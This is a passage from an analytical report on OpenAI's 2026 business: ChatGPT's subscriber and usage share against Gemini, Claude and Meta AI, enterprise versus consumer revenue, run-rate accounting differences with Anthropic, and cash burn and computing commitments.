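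The comparison is fairer if the earlier figure includes business users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* repeats OpenAI's February count of more than 9 million business users, which brings that month's total to about 59 million, or 6.6% of weekly users. The total therefore grew by about 70% rather than doubling. If the number of business users had doubled to 18 million, there would have been about 82 million personal subscribers in December, 64% more than in February.

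OpenAI has not said how many of the new subscribers chose a cheap plan. Go, which became available worldwide only in January, costs less than half as much as Plus, though Faisal calls Plus the cheapest plan. At US list prices, 41 million new subscribers would bring in about $3.9 billion a year on Go or $9.8 billion on Plus. The timing of Go's release suggests that it accounts for a good part of the rise. If so, subscriptions grew much faster than subscription revenue.

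### How ChatGPT did against its rivals

Several firms estimate how many people use each chatbot, and their estimates differ widely because they measure different things. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked US adults in February which chatbots they ever use. Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, estimates daily US users in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief published in May.

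PPC Land (2026) reports Similarweb's data on shares of website visits in late May. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, cites estimates of worldwide users from Sensor Tower, an app-data firm. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite, which used Similarweb data to combine web visits with mobile app sessions.

| What the estimate measures | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
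|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it, February (Pew) | 44% | 24% | 6% |
| Share of US daily app users, April (Apptopia) | 38.1% | About 25% | 13.1% |
| Share of worldwide web traffic, late May (Similarweb) | 52.7% | Over 25% | 8.9% |
| Share of worldwide users, end of May (Sensor Tower) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Share of sessions on six chatbots, September (Graphite) | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

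ChatGPT was first on every measure, but its lead was shrinking on most of them. Its share of web traffic was about 76% a year earlier, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Because the whole market was growing, its share could fall without ChatGPT losing users. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's monthly users at 1.1 billion in the same month that its share fell below half for the first time.

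Graphite's much higher figure probably reflects how often people open ChatGPT on their phones. The figure also leaves out Meta AI, and no count of this kind includes people who use Google's AI inside ordinary search.

The total number of sessions is perhaps more informative than the share. Graphite found that ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 through June 2026, while weekly users rose by at least 100 million. The average user must therefore have opened the website or phone app less often. Graphite does not count the desktop apps, where the longest agent jobs run, so some people may have moved to those. Still, the flat sessions are a poor sign for OpenAI, which wanted its mass audience to use ChatGPT more heavily. Sessions began to rise again in July 2026 and reached a record 61 billion in September.

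Similarweb's figures in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) show that Meta AI's monthly US app users grew 435% in a year, compared with 349% for Claude, 87% for ChatGPT and 31% for Gemini. ChatGPT started from a far larger base, so its 87% could easily represent more people. In August, Meta AI overtook Gemini as the second-largest chatbot app in the US by daily users, with 17.7% to Gemini's 17.2%, according to the September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Claude had fallen to 14.4% from a July peak of 16.6%.

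### How many people were unhappy

OpenAI acknowledged in its farewell to Sora that some private users were disappointed. Families and campaigners had more serious worries. By March, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In August, it launched ChatGPT for Teens. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) dismissed the product based on early impressions.

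In October, the child safety group Common Sense Media called the teen version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk after extensive testing found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The criticism is serious, but it does not show that the focus on work made the product worse, or how many families shared the concern.

App data gives a better idea of scale. In a September brief on whether there was a backlash against chatbots, Apptopia reported that US downloads of the eight largest chatbot apps were 28% lower in August than at their March high. Daily use, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, had fallen for three months in a row. Time per user, excluding Grok, rose 6.8% in August, so the people who stayed were using the apps more. The summer decline is weak evidence of anger at OpenAI in particular, because it affected most of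 the apps and school holidays may explain some of it.

Some people seem to be moving from ChatGPT to Claude. The July edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) compared people's habits in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second chatbot. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT afterwards. In the three other pairings Apptopia studied, such as Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT, people spent more time in the app they already had.

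But these people were a minority. In the second quarter, 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps regularly used only one, which suggests that most ChatGPT users were not comparing it with other chatbots.

### Why the figures cannot show what the new focus caused

OpenAI changed its strategy for everyone at once, so there is no group of users still under the old strategy to compare against. For example, if the cuts to personal products drove away 50 million people while a better model attracted 150 million, the audience would grow by 100 million and the cuts would look harmless.

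OpenAI started selling Go worldwide in January 2026, began showing ads in February, and released GPT-5.6 and its redesigned desktop app on the same day in July. The rise in sessions since July could come from any of these changes or from something else. ChatGPT Work is unlikely to be the main cause, because Graphite counts only websites and phone apps, where free users could not use Work.

Claude's share of daily US app users rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, and much of that growth came before Simo's remarks could have had any effect. Comscore's March ranking, reported by PPC Land, shows Claude up 130% since February. Gizmodo wrote at the time that Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon had made the company one of the biggest news stories in the world for weeks. Some people may have switched to Claude because of that dispute, whatever they thought of ChatGPT's features.

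The earlier trend is the best available guide to the effect of the new focus. ChatGPT's share in Apptopia's data fell from 69.1% to 45.3% during 2025, as Nolan reported, or about two percentage points a month. From January to April 2026 it fell by about 2.4 points a month. Neither this series nor the count of weekly users shows a clear break in March. The new focus therefore probably did not have a large and immediate effect in either direction, but a slow effect could easily fail to show up in these numbers.

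OpenAI could learn more from its own records. Subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland got dots only in December, later than subscribers elsewhere. The company could compare how many Pro subscribers cancelled in the two groups of countries during the autumn, and how that difference changed once both groups had dots.

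## Whether business customers came

On 8 April, Dresser wrote that enterprise customers, meaning organisations and developers, accounted for more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue and were on track to match consumers by the end of 2026. Enterprise revenue matched consumer revenue months earlier than that. But OpenAI's total revenue stopped growing in the autumn, and Anthropic was still selling far more to businesses.

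### Enterprise revenue overtakes consumer revenue

On 14 August, Sarah Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had passed consumer revenue. TNW quotes her as saying that enterprise revenue had started the year at 40% of the total and then "accelerated much faster than expected". On 4 November, Greg Brockman said that businesses brought in more than half of revenue, after a very hard first half of the year, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (Lü, 2026), from the Chinese outlet Yicai. Six days later, Friar said the split was half and half, DoNews reported in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (Yang, 2026).

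Friar also said that enterprise revenue had doubled between the second and third quarters, while consumer sales had grown 20%. These claims can be checked against total revenue, which rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion over the same period. If enterprise revenue exactly doubled, it was about 37% of the total in the second quarter and 49% in the third. The second-quarter share is lower than the one Dresser gave in April. If enterprise revenue instead grew by 90%, the shares would be 42% and 53%, which fits nearly everything OpenAI's managers said during the year. Friar was probably rounding up a little, but the claim that businesses bring in about half of revenue looks sound.

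OpenAI's annualized enterprise revenue grew to roughly two and a half times its earlier level in six months, from a little under $10 billion at the end of March (40% of the total) to about $25 billion in September (half of the total). Consumer revenue also grew over that period, so the rise in enterprise's share was not caused by a shrinking consumer business.

July seems to have been an especially good month. TNW reports that revenue rose 20% from June and sales to business customers rose 32%. *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), from the Chinese site IT Home, gives the 20% as the growth in consumer revenue alone. TNW's version is more likely, because Yang Chen's article for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn reports that Friar later gave the same figure for the whole company at a Goldman Sachs conference. If so, consumer revenue grew only about 9% in July.

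### What businesses were using

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early July, up from 4 million at the end of April. That is growth of roughly 10% a month, down from more than 70% in the first quarter. The weekly count is only a loose guide to revenue because it doesn't show how heavily people use Codex.

Businesses also bought OpenAI products other than Codex. In April, Dresser reported that OpenAI's API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. She named Goldman Sachs and State Farm among the new customers, and Oracle and Uber among those using the Frontier platform.

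Several products reportedly contributed to the strong third quarter. Lü points to the GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (Sun, 2026), citing The Information, says OpenAI had put more resources into Codex and that demand for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the image models had raised API sales. Friar mentioned coding, cybersecurity and the dots assistants, and said products for small and medium-sized businesses had grown more that quarter than in the previous six combined.

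OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September and introduced dots on 29 September, one day before the quarter ended, so neither can have contributed much. GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work had been on sale since 9 July and are more likely to have contributed. But Codex was growing before either was released, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of ChatGPT Work from that of GPT-5.6.

The growth in enterprise revenue is also weaker evidence about Simo's larger aim of turning ChatGPT's whole audience into high-compute users. A bank that connects its own software to OpenAI's API adds to enterprise revenue even if none of its staff use ChatGPT. In July, ChatGPT had about 200 weekly users for every weekly Codex user.

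### Quarterly revenue and the run rate

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, an average of $3.3 billion a month. Its annualized revenue at the end of the quarter was about $50 billion, equivalent to $4.2 billion in one month. Both figures can be right because sales were lower in July and August. For example, months of $2.6 billion, $3.2 billion and $4.2 billion add up to $10 billion.

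The figures fit this simple definition less neatly. In mid-August, OpenAI's annualized revenue was already more than $40 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). If that was July's revenue multiplied by twelve, July brought in at least $3.3 billion. With $4.2 billion in September, at most $2.5 billion of the quarter's revenue would be left for August. Revenue would have had to fall by about a quarter in August and then rise by about two thirds in September, which is hard to believe of a company reporting rapid growth.

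The likely explanation is that OpenAI does not simply multiply a month's revenue by twelve. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI takes the money from active subscriptions and adds a projection of a year's usage, based on recent data. Suppose subscriptions bring in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, and customers who pay by use spent $500 million last week, or $26 billion a year at that pace. Annualized revenue would then be $50 billion, even if usage was much lower three weeks earlier.

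Calculated this way, the number exceeds actual sales while usage is rising. It can also change quickly if a few large customers have a busy or quiet week. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

Because the two measures differ, news about OpenAI's sales could be good and bad in the same week. On 14 August, Friar told shareholders about the $40 billion. Four days later, SiliconANGLE published Wheatley's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). Revenue had grown only 18% in the second quarter, which ended in June, before the July surge. The reverse happened in late autumn, when the quarterly figure published in November was excellent but the newer annualized figure was poor.

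### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

In September, Reuters, Axios and others reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the September figure was actually almost $50 billion, a difference that was not due to lost business.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the larger, earlier figure was meant to let investors compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud providers, which keep part of what the customer pays. If a customer spends $100 this way, Anthropic can record all $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship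 and is responsible for delivering the service.

The method changes reported revenue but not profit. If the provider keeps $16 of the $100, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a $16 expense, while a company using OpenAI's method reports $84 of revenue and no such expense. Both have $84 left for other expenses.

Anthropic pays its cloud partners roughly 16% of the sales they make, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. OpenAI's partners evidently keep much more. At 16%, they would need to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's services a year to account for a $20 billion difference, and customers were spending less than that on OpenAI in total. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, probably accounts for most of the difference.

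The right September figure for tracking OpenAI's growth is $50 billion, because the company calculated its earlier totals the same way. Comparing the $70 billion figure with the November one would wrongly suggest a collapse.

### The pause in October and November

On 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, little changed from two months earlier. Constantin puts this nearly 20% below OpenAI's target, which implies a target of about $62 billion.

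OpenAI could have reached that $62 billion target by growing about 11% a month from the end of September, little more than half its July pace. The target also fits a forecast that Yicai reported on 9 October, in which OpenAI expected annualized revenue of $70 billion by the end of 2026. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have brought the figure to about $62 billion or $63 billion in November.

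In the statements that Forlini quotes, OpenAI did not dispute the figure. It said it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. It also pointed to advertising and its Daybreak cybersecurity products.

OpenAI's reply covered the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, while the Journal was describing what happened afterwards. Enterprise revenue could have doubled in that quarter, from an annualized $12.5 billion in June to $25 billion in September, and then not grown in October or November. OpenAI's answer would have been stronger if it had included an enterprise figure for either of those months.

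OpenAI's own numbers show that advertising revenue was growing. If total revenue was flat over the same period, revenue from subscriptions and business sales combined may have shrunk slightly, although the totals are rounded too heavily to be sure. Enterprise sales may have kept growing while revenue from consumer subscriptions fell, but the rising number of subscribers makes this less likely.

The pause covered only two months, and OpenAI's growth had been uneven before, rising from 18% in the second quarter to nearly 50% in the third. Businesses were apparently still paying at the rate they had reached in September, so the pause did not undo the summer's gains, but OpenAI had planned for them to pay more.

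### Why customers did not spend more

The people who spoke to the Journal blamed GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was impressed by how well OpenAI's system operates a computer. A disappointing model could well hold back sales, because customers who pay by use can switch to a competitor the same day.

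According to Landymore, insiders also said that customers had not increased their spending. Friar had described the beginnings of this in August, when she told shareholders that enterprise customers "have moved from tokenmaxxing to focusing on cost per unit of intelligence". Tokenmaxxing is slang for using as many tokens as possible. TNW takes her to mean that companies had stopped letting staff run up open-ended AI bills without showing what they got for the money.

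Friar had advised customers to compare the bill with the value of the completed work. A customer who does this will pay for an expensive model when it does the job better, but will also notice when a cheaper one does it just as well.

On 30 September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Sun reports matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of complex software tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. A company paying $10 a task for 1,000 tasks a month would see its bill fall from $10,000 to $2,000 if it switched to a model that costs $2 a task. OpenAI would then earn the same amount only if the company gave it five times as much work.

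The release came just as revenue stopped rising, so price cuts may explain part of the pause. OpenAI has not published how many customers switched to the cheaper model or how much more work they gave it, so this is a guess. If so, businesses could be using OpenAI more each month without paying it more. That would be awkward for the plan Simo described in March, because she wanted heavy users partly for the higher prices they would pay.

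Competition from open-source models also gave OpenAI reason to cut prices. Companies can run these models, which anyone can download, and many of the best come from China. Brockman told shareholders in August that it was wrong to think open source is cheaper. *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* (Hu, 2026) reports that Friar made a similar case in early September, saying that OpenAI was undercutting these rivals on cost. If OpenAI has to keep undercutting them, it will need much more use to raise its revenue.

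### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, around the time OpenAI began carrying out its plan.

The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. The first-quarter amounts are calculated from OpenAI's reported growth rate and Anthropic's half-year total. The last column lowers Anthropic's revenue by 8%, to bring it closer to what OpenAI's method would give, because cloud partners keep about 16% of the sales they make and those sales were half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

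| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic, as reported | Anthropic, without partners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Second | 6.7 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Third | 10.0 | 17.0 | 15.6 |

The share of Anthropic's sales that went through partners may have changed since 2025, but this can't reverse the result. Even if partners had made every sale and kept 16% of the revenue, Anthropic would have had about $14.2 billion left in the third quarter.

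The September figures suggest that OpenAI's revenue would be about 40% higher if it counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. Asplund's estimate in the spring implied the same ratio. OpenAI's third quarter would then come to about $14 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion. So Anthropic was ahead by roughly a fifth in what customers paid and by more than half in what each company kept.

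These totals make OpenAI's sales to businesses look larger than they are, because half of its revenue comes from consumers. It took in about $5 billion from enterprise customers in the third quarter, or $9 billion if all the estimated partner sales are included. Anthropic also has individual subscribers, but even if they accounted for a fifth of its revenue, it would have sold more than $13 billion to businesses.

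OpenAI stopped falling behind Anthropic in percentage growth in the third quarter. Its revenue grew nearly 50%, while Anthropic's grew about 47%, down from more than 140% in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). According to the article, which comes from Bloomberg, OpenAI regained momentum through better models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. The gap in dollars still widened, from $4.8 billion to $7 billion, because Anthropic's revenue was already larger.

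Anthropic's figures are also more reliable. They come from the prospectus it published before selling shares in November, whereas OpenAI's come from Friar's interviews and from people who heard the figures on investor calls.

Friar thinks that part of Anthropic's advantage came from selling through several cloud providers. She said in November that Anthropic had shown her how powerful this was, and that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's Azure cloud had restricted the company. Now that the restriction is gone, she expects such sales to help OpenAI a great deal in 2027. This is plausible, since many companies already have accounts with those providers. It also suggests that OpenAI's slow start with businesses had causes that a better ChatGPT could not have fixed.

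By December, OpenAI faced competition from Google as well as Anthropic. Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, showing that Google's new Neon model gained market share within days of its release in late November. Developers on OpenRouter can change models easily, so they are likely to switch sooner than a large company with a yearly contract.

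## Whether the revenue can pay for the computing

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had costs of about $23.5 billion. Computing accounts for much of the difference. Simo planned to get ChatGPT's users to use more computing and pay more for it, which helps OpenAI's finances only if the payments rise faster than the cost.

### Two kinds of computing cost

When someone sends ChatGPT a request, chips in a data centre work out the answer. AI companies call this inference, and every request adds to the total cost.

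Training a model, which happens before anyone can use it, costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion people use the result. More customers therefore make training easier to pay for, as long as each one brings in more revenue than OpenAI spends on their inference. But OpenAI has to keep paying for training because competitors keep releasing better models.

Training seems to be the larger cost. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that Microsoft billed OpenAI $17.2 billion for 2025. About $10.6 billion of that was for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly training, and $6 billion was for serving customers. The Decoder reported that in early 2026 OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training. About two thirds of the planned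 spending would therefore not depend directly on how much people use ChatGPT.

### How to measure a loss

Suppose a company sells AI translation and takes in $100 million in a year. It spends $60 million on the chips that do the translating, $90 million on training its next model, and $30 million on sales and administration. These costs include $20 million of wages paid in shares instead of cash.

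Investors also hold rights to receive shares later. Those rights gain $50 million in value as the company becomes more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss, although nobody pays anything. Finally, the company delays paying $25 million of chip bills until next year and spends $10 million on servers whose cost its accounts will spread over later years.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
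|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Revenue minus the cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue | 40% |
| Operating loss | $180 million of costs minus $100 million of revenue | $80 million |
| Adjusted operating loss | Operating loss without the $20 million of wages paid in shares | $60 million |
| Net loss | Operating loss plus the $50 million change in investors' rights | $130 million |
| Cash burn | Adjusted loss, minus $25 million of unpaid bills, plus $10 million of servers | $45 million |

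A journalist could correctly report that this company lost $130 million or that it burned $45 million in cash. But comparing the $130 million loss with next year's cash burn would not show that the business was recovering.

### OpenAI's reported results

The best-known figures for OpenAI use three of these measures. All four come from leaks, since OpenAI has not published its accounts.

| Figure | Measure | Period | Origin |
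|---|---|---|---|
| $38.5 billion | Net loss | 2025 | Leaked audited accounts |
| $3.7 billion | Cash burn | First quarter of 2026 | Leaked shareholder documents |
| $10.9 billion | Adjusted operating loss | Third quarter of 2026 | Leaked investor documents |
| $45 billion | Expected cash burn | 2026 | Unnamed people familiar with the finances |

The 2025 accounts are the most reliable, because auditors had checked them and people familiar with the matter confirmed them to a second outlet, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* (2026). OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, so its operating loss was $20.9 billion.

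The net loss was much larger because of OpenAI's former structure. Until late 2025, its investors held convertible rights instead of ordinary shares. Zitron reports a $41.6 billion loss from the rising value of those rights and similar items, which brought the total net loss to $60.4 billion. Of that total, $21.8 billion was attributed to other owners and $38.5 billion to OpenAI. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the charge for the rights was roughly $30 billion. That may be OpenAI's share of the $41.6 billion, though neither article explains the difference.

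The same person said that OpenAI lost $8 billion, excluding the charge and other non-cash costs such as shares for staff and computing credits from Microsoft. That figure is closer to the cash OpenAI used, but it makes the business look better than it is. Paying staff in shares leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company, and OpenAI will need cash for its computing once the credits run out.

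The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives three widely different measures for the quarter: $3.7 billion in cash burned, an operating loss of $9.3 billion and a net loss of more than $21.3 billion. The net loss again included a paper charge for investors' rights, of $12.4 billion, although the Financial Times' source had not expected the charge to recur. The figures come from a report in The Information, which Reuters could not immediately verify, according to Dey (2026), in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*.

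The Wall Street Journal saw documents showing that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The Chinese finance site Jinrongjie reports in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) that this figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Adding that pay gives a loss of $13.5 billion, which matches the operating loss the Financial Times reported separately.

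OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, compared with $1.50 in the second. That is a big improvement, but revenue rose by $3.3 billion while costs rose by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If this continued, the loss per dollar of revenue would keep shrinking toward 24 cents but never reach zero. Some of the extra cost was surely for training, so OpenAI didn't necessarily lose money on its new customers.

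### An uncertain gross margin

Gross margin would show more directly whether OpenAI makes money on its customers, but the reported figures conflict. The audited accounts put the cost of revenue at $7.5 billion for 2025, which works out to a margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's "adjusted" gross margin had fallen to 33%, below the company's target of 46%.

The two calculations may treat free users differently. OpenAI recorded $527 million of its Microsoft bill as sales and marketing, and some of that may be the cost of answering free users. Counting free use as marketing raises a company's reported gross margin without changing its total loss.

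The margin for the first quarter of 2026 was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (Long, 2026) takes this as a sign that serving customers was becoming cheaper. But 39% is below the 43% for 2025 as a whole. If OpenAI calculated both figures the same way, its margin was higher later in 2025 and then fell.

### Why the cash burn rose

*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reported on 1 December that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and had expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, according to Yang's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026).

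After the first quarter's $3.7 billion, a total of $45 billion leaves about $41 billion for the remaining nine months. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses in the second and third quarters total only $21 billion. Unless the fourth quarter's loss is about $20 billion, OpenAI is also paying for things not yet recorded as costs, such as equipment or prepaid computing. Yang attributes the spending to large computing contracts and hardware, and mentions a custom AI chip named Jalapeno and a consumer device.

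OpenAI may have spent some of the money earlier than planned. According to Long, the company used to expect to burn $57 billion in cash in 2027 and now expects to burn $40 billion. The total for 2026 and 2027 has therefore risen from $82 billion to $85 billion, a much smaller increase than the 80% overrun for 2026 alone.

OpenAI is in no danger of running out of money soon. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. If it burns about $14 billion in the last quarter and the forecast $40 billion in 2027, it will have roughly $46 billion at the end of that year without raising more. If it burns 80% more than forecast in 2027, it will have about $14 billion left.

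### What OpenAI plans to spend

Altman once spoke of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion of computing by 2030. *OpenAI's Staggering Financial Blueprint*, from the newsletter Think Intelligence, calls this a "recalibration". Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the figure was more than 40% higher in a July presentation.

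| Amount | When it was current | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 2025 | Altman's total for infrastructure commitments |
| $1.15 trillion | 2025 | An investor's tally of deals with suppliers, 2025 to 2035 |
| $665 billion | End of 2025 | Estimated commitments to cloud providers, to 2030 |
| $600 billion | February 2026 | Target for spending on computing, to 2030 |
| $750 billion | Earlier in 2026 | Expected cost of computing contracts, to 2030 |
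| $856 billion | July 2026 | Projected spending on computing |

The venture investor Tunguz got the $1.15 trillion figure by adding up OpenAI's announced deals. Part of the drop to $600 billion may come only from counting fewer years. It is also unclear how much of each amount OpenAI has to pay. OpenAI can lower a spending target whenever it likes, but it owes money under a contract even if demand falls. The Decoder describes the $665 billion as planned spending, while Long describes it as purchase commitments and adds that most of it does not appear on OpenAI's balance sheet.

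Anthropic has signed large contracts too, worth $517 billion compared with OpenAI's $750 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. At third-quarter rates, OpenAI's contracts equal almost 19 years of its revenue, or about 13 years if it counted sales through partners as Anthropic does. Anthropic's contracts equal less than eight years of its revenue.

### What the 2030 forecast requires

OpenAI told investors in February that its revenue would exceed $280 billion in 2030, with consumers and enterprises each bringing in nearly half. The $280 billion must be for that year alone, although Think Intelligence calls it cumulative. OpenAI expects $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, which would add up to half of $280 billion with three years still to go.

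To grow from $50 billion to $280 billion in four years, OpenAI's revenue must increase 5.6-fold, or about 54% a year. That rate slightly understates the growth needed, because the $50 billion is an annualized figure and the $280 billion is a full year's revenue. Starting from the $35 billion that OpenAI expects for all of 2026, revenue must grow 68% a year.

OpenAI grew much faster than that in 2026, but the forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 is harder to believe. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gave that forecast the day before the Journal reported that revenue had paused at $50 billion a year. To meet the forecast from that starting point, OpenAI would have to grow about 11% every month. After that, it would need to grow only 39% a year to reach $280 billion.

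An equal split between consumers and enterprises would mean $140 billion of the forecast $280 billion comes from consumers. OpenAI has separately forecast $100 billion of advertising revenue in 2030. If both forecasts still apply, ads would supply more than two thirds of the consumer half. Consumer revenue would then depend more on selling ads to a huge audience than on Simo's plan to turn that audience into high-compute users.

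Even if OpenAI meets these targets, revenue may not cover the computing before 2030. If revenue grew steadily between 2027 and 2030, it would total about $770 billion over the five years from 2026. In July, OpenAI planned to spend $856 billion on computing over that period, and it would also have to pay its staff. The July presentation forecast a cash burn of $278 billion for the five years. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) contrasts this with a tenfold rise in revenue.

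OpenAI started 2026 with about $40 billion and raised $122 billion by the end of March. If it burns $278 billion, it will have to find more than $100 billion elsewhere.

### Whether costs will fall faster than prices

The argument that OpenAI will become profitable depends heavily on the falling cost of each task. Suppose a task sells for $1 and costs 61 cents to serve, which gives the 39% margin of early 2026. If better chips and software halve the cost and the price stays the same, the margin rises to about 70%. OpenAI once projected that margin for 2029, according to Tunguz.

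Such a change would cut the revenue OpenAI needs by almost half. In the first quarter, it had costs of about $11.5 billion other than those of serving customers, mostly for research and development. To cover costs at that rate, it would need revenue of about $118 billion a year with a 39% margin, but only $66 billion with a 70% margin. Both amounts assume that OpenAI stops increasing its spending on research, which it shows no sign of doing.

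Sceptics reply that competition will force OpenAI to pass the savings on to customers. If the price of the task also halves, the margin returns to 39%, and OpenAI earns 19.5 cents per task instead of 39, so it has to do twice as many tasks to earn the same profit. The low price of GPT-6.1 Sol is consistent with this argument, but OpenAI has not said how much cheaper that model is to run than GPT-6 Astra.

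Anthropic's results support the optimists. It sells much the same kind of service, and its operating loss was only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. It also generated $2.6 billion in cash, according to Yang. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a forecast that Anthropic would not break even until 2028. So a company can come close to paying for its computing at roughly this size. But unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a billion people using its chatbot, most of them for free, and it may find it hard to match Anthropic's margins while it serves them.

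### Whether OpenAI is short of chips or customers

Friar has argued that OpenAI could sell more if it had more computing power. If she is right, large commitments are less risky than they look, because paying customers will quickly use the capacity of each new data centre.

The autumn figures don't fit this argument well. OpenAI's revenue hardly changed in October and November, even though its spending was rising sharply. OpenAI also cut prices, which a company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to do. Revenue may have stayed flat because OpenAI was paying for data centres that were not yet running, or using its new chips for training. But two months of flat revenue are at least a sign that OpenAI can be short of customers as well as chips.

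The risk is greatest if OpenAI has to pay for capacity before it has the sales. The bank HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030, according to Fortune. That estimate is out of date because OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, increased its revenue forecasts and changed its spending plans. So far OpenAI has been better at predicting sales than spending. Its expected revenue for 2026 is about 16% above the earlier forecast, while its expected cash burn is 80% above.

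### What a prospectus would settle

A company that sells shares to the public in the US has to publish audited accounts in its prospectus. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, preferred to wait for OpenAI to publish its own accounts before judging the leaked 2025 accounts.

The most useful number would be the gross margin for each group of customers, with the cost of free users stated separately. Simo's plan would make financial sense if OpenAI earned a higher margin on people who run agents all day than on people who ask short questions. If the margin on heavy users were lower, OpenAI would need to raise prices or tighten usage limits before it sought more of them. A prospectus might not include these figures, because companies don't always break down their costs this finely.

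Sales growth would also be easier to interpret if OpenAI reported changes in price and use separately. Suppose customers use three times as many tokens as a year ago and pay twice as much in total. The price per token has then fallen by a third, so gross margin improves only if the cost per token has fallen by more.

Whether the sceptics are right to fear OpenAI's commitments depends mostly on when the payments are due and how much OpenAI can cancel. If it owes $60 billion in 2028 and can cancel half, a bad year would hurt, but OpenAI might survive it. If it owes $150 billion and can cancel nothing, it would need either the revenue it has forecast or investors willing to cover the shortfall.

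## The steps toward a stock market listing

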